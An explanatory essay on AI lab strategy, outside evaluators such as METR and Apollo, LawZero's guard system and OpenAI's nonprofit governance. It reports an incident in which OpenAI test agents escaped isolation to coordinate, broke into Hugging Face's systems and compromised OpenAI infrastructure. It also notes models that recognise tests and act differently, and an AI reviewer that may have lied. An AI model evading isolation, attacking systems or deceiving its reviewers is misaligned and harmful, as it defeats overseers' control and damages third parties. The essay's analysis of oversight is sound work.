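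Anthropic began to offer Claude to the public a few months after that, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Amodei told Perrigo that holding Claude back was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". He compared the episode to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if they cooperated. But OpenAI had not agreed to hold anything back in 2022, and it knew about Claude only through rumour.

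### Whether Anthropic promised not to lead

Some early supporters believed that Anthropic had gone further and promised not to push the frontier of capabilities at all. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who provided some of Anthropic's first funding, got that impression from talking to Amodei. So did the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who spoke to Amodei at length in October 2022. As Gwern understood the policy, Anthropic would build models at the frontier for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for another lab to move first.

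In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable model available to the public. Critics accused the company of breaking a promise to stay behind the frontier. Several employees replied that it had never explicitly committed to this and that staying behind had been a priority only for a time. One who joined in 2023 had hardly heard of the idea before Claude 3 came out, while others insisted that it had been common knowledge in 2022.

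Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because it is about private conversations. Anthropic's 2023 essay contains no such promise. In it, the company said that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier abilities. It also warned against letting safety-conscious researchers fall far behind the frontier. A reader could reasonably have expected Anthropic to avoid leading, but the company had left itself free to lead.

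A lab that releases only second-best models can still do most of the research for which Anthropic says it needs frontier systems, and it gives its rivals less to catch up with, but it loses influence. Amodei now writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, because it can pull the others up more forcefully, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind.

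### How much a new lab speeds up the others

Mowshowitz takes this admission as evidence against the strategy. In his view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top on safety, which encourages its rivals to do both. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate. On this view, the company slightly improves its rivals' behaviour but leaves everyone less time before superintelligence arrives, when it could have had some of the same influence from second place.

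OpenAI and Anthropic have pushed each other at different times. According to Daily Sabah, Amodei moved Anthropic researchers onto reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI evaluation company Arena, said that whenever either company releases something, people expect the other to follow soon.

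Anthropic's defenders can reply that other companies would have advanced AI anyway. Google and Microsoft had far more money and could read the same research on scaling, so the field might have moved nearly as fast without a small start-up. This argument was more convincing in 2021 than it is now, because Anthropic has become a leading company and its absence would presumably make more difference. Amodei also argues that not building the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers. That would be a good reason for democratic countries not to abandon AI, but it does not show that they needed another lab when Google and OpenAI were already building it.

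A better reply is that extra time helps more at some stages than at others. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers now have systems worth studying. If so, a lab might be justified in speeding the field up slightly early on to gain the power to slow it down later. This works only if the lab does slow down when the time comes and other labs follow. Anthropic took a small step in this direction in late 2026 when it delayed a training run.

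Karpf reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably when Amodei first proposed slowing down in September 2026. They gave up little by responding that way. Karpf thinks Amodei already has too much power, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A lab that gains influence by leading also gains a large financial interest in how and when everyone slows down.

### A worked example

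A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. Its numbers are purely illustrative.

Suppose that one lab will build the decisive system, the one whose safety determines whether a catastrophe happens. Without the new lab, the risk is rₒ. The entrant has a probability p of building the decisive system itself, and in that case the risk is rₑ. If another lab builds it, the entrant's influence has reduced that lab's risk by d. Entry also speeds everyone up, which adds a to the total. With the entrant, the risk is therefore

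p × rₑ + (1 − p)(rₒ − d) + a.

This is lower than rₒ when

p(rₒ − rₑ) + (1 − p)d > a.

Let p = 0.25, rₒ = 0.20, rₑ = 0.12 and d = 0.02. The entrant's own care is then worth 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02, and its influence on the others is worth 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.015. Entry helps only if a is below 0.035, which means that acceleration must add less than 3.5 percentage points to the risk. Changing the assumptions moves this limit a great deal:

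| Assumption changed | Entry helps only if a is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.035 |
| The entrant is twice as likely to be decisive (p = 0.5) | 0.050 |
| Rivals copy nothing (d = 0) | 0.020 |
| The entrant is only slightly safer than the others (rₑ = 0.18) | 0.020 |
| Rivals copy nothing and the entrant is only slightly safer | 0.005 |
| Rivals become less careful, perhaps because they lose cautious staff (d = −0.02) | 0.005 |

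A lab cannot change these quantities independently. Moving into the lead raises p and, if Amodei is right, d, but it also raises a. Suppose a lab moves from the back of the field to the front, raising p from 0.1 to 0.4 and d from 0.01 to 0.03, with the two risk levels as before. The left side of the inequality rises from 0.017 to 0.050, so taking the lead is worthwhile only if the extra acceleration adds less than 0.033. Competition may also force the entrant to cut its precautions, which would bring rₑ closer to rₒ.

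The answer also depends on how hard the technical problem is. Anthropic's 2023 essay describes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing safety methods are largely sufficient, so both risks are low and it matters little who builds the decisive system. In intermediate scenarios, a great deal of careful scientific and engineering work can prevent a catastrophe, and the case for a careful entrant is strongest. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can make such a system safe. Both risks are then high and almost equal, and nearly all the good the entrant can do is in d, by warning the world in time to stop.

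Anthropic wrote that it should always assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it was not. Amodei told Perrigo that, if safety proved nearly impossible, he would want "very strong evidence" to show governments. The ambiguous biology results suggest that such evidence may be hard to get, and critics complain that the company has never publicly said what evidence would convince it.

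Nobody has measured any of the five quantities. Figures for rₒ and rₑ are personal judgements. Sales and test scores show roughly which lab is ahead, but not which will build a decisive system, or whether there will be only one. Researchers can count safety frameworks but don't know how much risk a framework removes, so d is a guess even where rivals have plainly copied something. For a, the most direct evidence is that Claude may have brought ChatGPT forward by three or four months, but nobody knows how much that extra time would have improved safety. In Gan's racing model, a fourth lab adds six percentage points of risk, well above the limit of 3.5 in the example, but that race is far more dangerous to begin with, and the fourth lab is no more careful than the rest.

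## Influencing the field without building frontier systems

An organisation that trains no frontier models cannot build the decisive system itself, and it probably speeds the field up very little. In the calculation above, p is then zero and a is close to zero, so the organisation's effect on the risk depends almost entirely on d, the amount by which it lowers the risk from other people's systems. With the numbers used there, a careful new lab lowers the risk by 0.035 minus the risk it adds by speeding up the field. An outsider that influenced the labs just as much would lower the risk by 0.02, which is better if the new lab's acceleration adds more than 0.015. But the labs can ignore an outsider much more easily than they can ignore a competitor.

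### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is building an AI system that would take no actions. Most frontier labs, by contrast, now sell agents, which are AI systems that act on their own, such as by running programs or sending messages. According to The Logic, LawZero's "Scientist AI" will have no memory or goals and is meant to serve as a check on other models. An agent with goals may have a reason to deceive the people who could stop it. Bengio hopes a system that only estimates what is true will have no such reason.

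Before another company's agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would be harmful and block it if the probability is above a set threshold (SiliconANGLE, 2025). If an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, a guard that catches 99% of the harmful ones but also blocks 1% of the rest would stop 99 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. A lab in a hurry would be tempted to raise the threshold until the interruptions stopped, which would let more harmful actions through.

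LawZero started in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million, or about US$216 million according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will help pay for an office in Berlin and for computing infrastructure in Canada, built with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had donated computing resources in July.

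This is a lot of money for a nonprofit, but only about a fifth of the $1 billion that Amodei expected a single frontier model to cost in 2024. LawZero may not need to match the labs' spending if a guard can be smaller than the agent it monitors, but nobody has shown that it can be. A guard that understands much less than the agent may miss a harmful plan, especially one spread over many harmless-looking steps.

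LawZero says it became a nonprofit to protect itself from market and government pressure. Two governments have now promised it far more than its first donors gave. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said that investing in Scientist AI would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". Governments have less reason than shareholders to rush a product to market, but they could still press for work that serves national interests.

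Even if Scientist AI works, the labs still have to use it. A cheap and accurate guard might spread as quickly as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, because customers want agents they can trust. But with the guard in place, a lab might also release an agent it would otherwise have held back, which would undo some of the safety gained.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence wants to build the most capable systems but stays out of the commercial race. Its founders' theory is that a company with no customers has no release dates to meet and can take as long as safety requires. IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes a plan to reach safe superintelligence in a single step.

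That is the opposite of Altman's argument for gradual release, which implies that a company going straight to superintelligence would miss the faults that users would have found while the stakes were low. On Ilya Sutskever's view, the products themselves do much of the damage by intensifying the race. ChatGPT partly supports both views, since it alerted regulators and also set off the investment frenzy.

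Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had ten employees when it raised $1 billion in September 2024. It raised another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, from investors including Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet. In July 2026 Nvidia invested again after a rare look at the company's research. SSI still had no product, and it said the deal would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. A month later, Globes reported that a first product might be close. If SSI starts selling models, it will face many of the pressures it was founded to avoid.

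Even if Safe Superintelligence keeps to its original plan, it has little influence on other labs for now. It keeps its research secret, so they cannot copy its safety methods. Secrecy may also make them less willing to slow down, as it can in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Almost all the good the company might do therefore depends on it building the decisive system itself, and on that system being safe.

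### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, now campaigns to stop the development of AGI, which it once hoped to make safe through technical research. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, under another name, to build AI. He soon became convinced that AI would be dangerous by default, and the institute spent most of the next two decades on the mathematics of making an AI pursue what people want. In 2020 it reported that its main research effort had made too little progress.

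In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, announced that the organisation would put policy work and public communication before research. MIRI had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that only an international agreement to stop frontier development would give people a good chance of survival. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made this case to a general audience in their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

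MIRI hopes that alarmed voters and officials will make governments stop all the labs together, which would remove the competitive pressure described in the racing models. It does not try to persuade one lab to be more careful than its rivals. MIRI can speak bluntly because this campaign requires no computing power and no lab's permission.

But an international halt would need the agreement of at least the United States and China, and a way to verify that both complied. In September 2026, after several weeks of public alarm, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", according to The Korea Times. Public argument still does some good even if it leads only to weaker rules, though MIRI thinks these would not be enough.

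Warnings about AGI can also attract people to it, since someone who hears that a machine could become powerful enough to end the world may decide to build it first. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. However, Altman had reasons to tease a critic, and these companies might have appeared anyway.

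### How evaluators get access

Evaluators such as METR test the labs' models and publish what they find. They cannot block a release, but they have influence because a lab's own assurances are not very convincing and are more credible when outsiders can check them. In return, evaluators can ask for access to the models, and they can tell the public when they did not get enough.

OpenAI has supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4 (2023). For years such testing mostly took place shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, gives three reasons why this is not enough. A lab may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the model could already do serious damage there. Many risks also depend on the lab's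 own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

In early 2026, METR assessed the risks at companies instead of testing one new model at a time. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) wrote that deeper access had let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that its earlier projects had needed. However, one reader of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* pointed to a footnote acknowledging that companies could have left the process silently at any time, and that METR had refrained from some unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. The reader concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

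### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and roughly 700 joined the attack. The Decoder reports that METR then urged companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Although no law required it, OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of this access in unusual detail.

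On the first visit, which lasted two days, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data and noted what seemed to be missing. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and on the last visit gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler search. METR estimates that the final collection covered a little over 90% of what the agents did on their main message board. The investigators had no legal power to demand any of this, but if their report criticised the data, OpenAI could improve the report only by supplying better data.

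OpenAI kept control of the investigation's scope. It set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, including one that OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and whether the test itself had contributed. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. Answers to those questions would probably be more useful to someone deciding how far to trust OpenAI. The investigation also did not cover two things OpenAI has reported: agents were using unauthorised message boards in training as early as May, and they went on compromising its own infrastructure after 13 July.

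The investigators also could not run experiments on the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use AI to read much of them, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that the model had lied.

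METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of computing services that OpenAI provided free. METR had the right to describe the general terms of the work. OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It stood by those conclusions but admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement when drafting and editing the report.

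Without METR and Redwood, nearly everything the public knew about the attack would have come from OpenAI and Hugging Face. The investigation is good evidence about what the agents did that week, but much weaker evidence about OpenAI, which chose most of the limits on the investigation and could have refused it altogether.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, leaders of the frontier labs called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up. The first step was to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic promised them the same access as its employees, and within days, on 12 September, Altman responded by promising that OpenAI would do the same. This is one of the clearer cases of one lab's safety pledge prompting another's.

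Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will check four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not behaved this way during internal use, and that the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable.

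*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These rules improve on a process that a company can leave silently, although an employee's warning could still stay private if no document supports it.

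METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. It may set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like contracting. He welcomes all four agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because OpenAI decides what each assessor may see and employees have much broader access.

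Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that, even with full access, the scheme may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the labs' decisions. Six people are a small team at a company with thousands of employees, and the published terms do not oblige OpenAI to delay a model because Apollo is worried about it.

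### When an outside check gives false comfort

A weak inspection can do harm if people treat it as a strong one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a lab's model has a serious hidden fault, and that an evaluator with good access would find such a fault half the time. If the evaluator reports nothing wrong, the chance of a fault falls to 0.10/0.90, or about 11%. If the evaluator works under restrictive terms of access and would find the fault only one time in ten, the chance falls to 0.18/0.98, or about 18%. The second report barely changes the estimate, but the lab can describe either one as an independent assessment that found no serious problem. Officials or customers who relax as much after the second report as after the first may be worse off than with no report.

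An evaluator can guard against this by publishing its limits as prominently as its findings, as METR did in August, though this only works if people read them. The evaluator must also be willing to disappoint its hosts. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report in October suggests that METR is willing to do so.

METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners and says these companies have also provided access to their models and free use of them, which METR uses for its research and engineering. Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a company that withdrew its cooperation would still take away much of what METR needs to do its job, and METR could not buy access to an unreleased model elsewhere. A law that gave evaluators a right of access to models would solve more of this problem than another source of funding.

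### Whether safety researchers should leave the labs

Outside organisations also need experienced people, and many of the most experienced work for the frontier labs. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and told Time magazine about an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among those who stayed. He said many of them had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they saw a decent chance that everything would spiral out of control.

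Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, and Coxon's resignation prompted him to explain why in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He thinks competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety. He is optimistic that engineers could build tools to limit the pace of progress, but doubts that politicians will act while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing. He also thinks a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He decided to join METR to show that independent checks are possible, and called for stricter reporting of incidents and near misses.

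In October the newsletter Transformer published Bengio's open letter to people still working at the labs, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He wrote that he had played down warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved. He asked readers to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be driving humanity towards catastrophe. He argued that the labs' safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the argument that an American company must build advanced AI before China or a less responsible rival does, saying that none of them is ready to do so safely.

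Bengio has a stake in this, because LawZero wants to hire these people and plans to raise billions more. He concedes that employees have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. An employee can examine a model during training, months before most evaluators see it, and can object to a decision before it becomes final.

Some researchers think this access is worth having even at a careless company. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in early 2025 that about ten concerned people inside such a company could still reduce the risk, provided they chose precautions that took few resources and did not get in their colleagues' way. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has argued that people inside a competitive company can find out which precautions are practical there, and that other companies may then adopt them. Evan Hubinger,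 Benton's former manager, has stayed at Anthropic although he puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, an estimate Benton believes is sincere.

Others stay because they worry that less conscientious people would replace them. According to Benton, many safety researchers feel this way, but also feel that they risk taking part in enormous harm if they continue. The strength of the argument for staying depends on the replacement. Suppose a researcher's work is worth 10 units of safety inside a lab and 5 outside it. If the replacement's work would be worth 8, staying adds only 2, so the outside job is the better choice. If the replacement's work would be worth 3, staying adds 7 and is the better choice. Researchers who are very hard to replace therefore have the best reason to stay, unless they would be equally hard to replace at METR or LawZero.

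A lab can replace one safety researcher who leaves, but it could not quickly replace most of a team, because few people have the necessary experience. A mass departure might force the lab to slow down or make concessions, but it might also leave the lab working at the same speed with fewer people able to notice problems. Bengio wrote to the whole group, but each reader has to decide without knowing what the others will do, much like the companies in the racing models.

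Embedded evaluators may make the choice less stark. About a month after Benton announced he was joining METR, six METR employees were working inside Anthropic. They can see some of what Anthropic's safety team sees, and their careers do not depend on the company, but they can stay only as long as Anthropic allows it.

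## Nonprofit control: OpenAI

OpenAI's founders wanted a check that the company could not dismiss the way a lab can dismiss an outside evaluator, so they gave final authority to a charity. The charity's board used that authority to remove the chief executive once, in November 2023. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

### How a charity can restrain a company

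The charity's certificate of incorporation states its mission, and its directors have a legal duty to pursue it. They choose the company's directors, who choose the chief executive. If the chief executive puts profit ahead of the mission, the company's directors can appoint a new one. If they refuse, the charity can replace them. If the charity's directors neglect the mission, the attorney general can sue them.

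David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit law, testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, he said that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit's board, and that the board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

The charity's control over the company can fail in several ways. Its directors may not find out what the company is doing. They may come to care more about the company's success than about the mission, especially if they also sit on the company's board. If they do act, employees can resign and investors can put their money elsewhere, which may leave the charity in control of very little.

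### The profit cap

OpenAI registered in Delaware as a corporation without stock on 8 December 2015, according to papers it later filed in California (OpenAI, 2017). Its purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, not "the private gain of any person", as quoted in *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal advocates and former OpenAI employees. Donors paid for the early work. Musk gave $38 million in the first years, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial.

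Donations could not pay for the computing power that larger models needed, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, that investors could fund for a return. Altman testified in 2026 that a for-profit structure had been the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

The new company capped that return at 100 times an investor's original stake, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. An early investor who put in $10 million, for example, would have a cap of $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

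The cap limited investors to a hundredfold return, so it would matter only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale. The founders thought a company with AGI might do that, and they wanted the public to get most of the gains. The cap also weakened one reason to hurry, because investors would get none of the profits beyond it. But it was so high that investors still had the usual reasons to want fast growth.

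Investors also accepted a weak legal position. The company's operating agreement put the mission above everything else. Not For Private Gain, a later letter to the attorneys general, stressed this point. Microsoft, the largest investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology, but not to AGI.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and Ilya Sutskever. The others were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They did not need permission from anyone else, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board. Microsoft learned of the decision only just before the public did.

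The staff had no vote either, but they could leave. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Microsoft had already offered to hire Altman and Brockman, and the letter said there would be jobs for everyone. Many employees also had money at stake, since they expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Some investors considered suing the board, according to a Reuters report cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). They would have had a difficult case because they had accepted terms that put the mission ahead of their returns.

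According to the staff letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. They could have been right in principle, because a charity devoted to safe AGI does not need to own a successful business. But the employees would have taken their knowledge to Microsoft and continued much the same work with no charity above them, so giving up the company might have done little to slow the technology.

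Altman came back on 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Bret Taylor became chairman. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up the following year.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to Altman's dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full findings.

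In a podcast interview that May, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She and McCauley concluded in an essay for The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves under pressure to make a profit. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct if it was proved.

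Toner's account and the review's finding can be reconciled, because part-time directors learn about safety largely from the chief executive. Directors who do not trust what he tells them cannot oversee safety, even if no particular product worries them.

The board had enough legal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out. It weakened its own position by barely explaining its reasons to the staff, not winning over Microsoft, and naming two interim chief executives in three days. If it had published its case and chosen a respected successor, it might have kept him out. But OpenAI's employees could still have left together, and a rich partner would still have wanted to hire them.

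The consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, arguing in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had plainly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least that November.

### How the attorneys general changed OpenAI's plan

By 2024 OpenAI needed far more money and wanted to offer investors ordinary shares. It argued that it had to become a more conventional company to raise the capital. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made part of a large investment conditional on OpenAI restructuring.

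In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation should run the whole business. The nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain objected that the directors would violate their duty by giving up nonprofit control over AGI, because that control was so important to the charitable purpose. Another coalition, Eyes on OpenAI, campaigned to keep OpenAI's charitable assets for public use. It has grown to more than 60 organisations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

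Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had begun reviewing the plan in October 2024 and hired an outside law firm and an investment bank to examine it. Delaware law has her represent a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Under pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI (2025) also wrote to Bonta that month to answer its critics, insisting that it was complying fully with its legal obligations and would continue to do so.

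The two attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to oppose a revised plan. The table is based on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the first proposal and the result.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What power does the nonprofit have? | It manages the company | That of a minority shareholder | It appoints directors and can halt releases |
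| Does the nonprofit govern AGI itself? | Yes | No | No |
| What is its financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

Under the old structure, OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's access to its technology by declaring that it had built AGI, so the nonprofit could in theory have kept AGI off the market. OpenAI has given up that power entirely. Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any with human-level intelligence, and a panel of independent experts must verify a declaration of AGI. After the restructuring, Microsoft owned about 27% of the company, slightly more than the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

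### What the agreements require

The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors through a special class of shares, called Class N. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) lists other decisions that need the Foundation's written approval, including changing the company's mission, selling the company, and giving any other shareholder a vote in electing directors.

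The other shareholders can oppose the Foundation only by removing directors themselves. According to Not For Private Gain, this takes a two-thirds vote of shareholders, and they may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against them, they would need about 90% of the remaining shares. That is impossible without Microsoft, but it becomes easier as new share issues dilute the Foundation's holding. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation could choose the replacements.

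On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. For example, if releasing a model would earn $2 billion but its safeguards were doubtful, OpenAI's directors could not consider the money, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh it against the danger.

The rule excludes shareholders' returns as a reason for directors' decisions, but it does not stop directors from treating commercial success as a means to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), OpenAI's chairman described the business as one of the two means of advancing that mission. A director who believes this could honestly argue that a release serves the mission because its revenue pays for safety research or because it keeps OpenAI ahead of a less careful rival. The rule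 also does not cover other matters on which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

The Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power. OpenAI set it up in 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, and the committee gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches, as Fortune (2024) reported. The 2025 agreements place the committee under the Foundation and require a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require extra precautions or halt a release, even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.

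The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but may attend all its meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the committee since September 2024.

The attorneys general also have a continuing role. Senior company executives must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for its special shares. Either side can take a dispute to court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone.

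This gives officials a good chance of stopping another attempt to remove the nonprofit from control, but much less influence over model releases, which the company need not announce to them in advance. California may hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to examine the transactions that require notice. An attorney general who thought the committee had allowed the release of a dangerous model would probably have to sue afterwards.

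### Who decides on a release

Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, as chief executive, then normally decides whether the model is safe enough to release, but he can designate someone else to decide, and the Safety and Security Committee can intervene, as Stokel-Walker explains. The committee therefore acts as a check on a process that the company runs, and it relies on the company's staff for most of its information.

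In late 2025 Kolter would not tell reporters whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential, according to Fortune (2025). When he had to answer in court the following May, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information before a final review had led to delays on many other occasions. He said nobody at the company had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), which reported the testimony in a September 2026 assessment, found it encouraging but noted that the public does not know which models were delayed or why.

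Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee exercises real oversight. It also answers part of a complaint by Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, who had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. But the two delays, which OpenAI did not resist, may have done the company little harm, so they do not show what would happen if the committee blocked a model that OpenAI badly needed.

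A more prominent delay came in September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns among the company's researchers and does not mention the committee. The company can evidently delay a product without the Foundation forcing it to, at least when its safety staff object.

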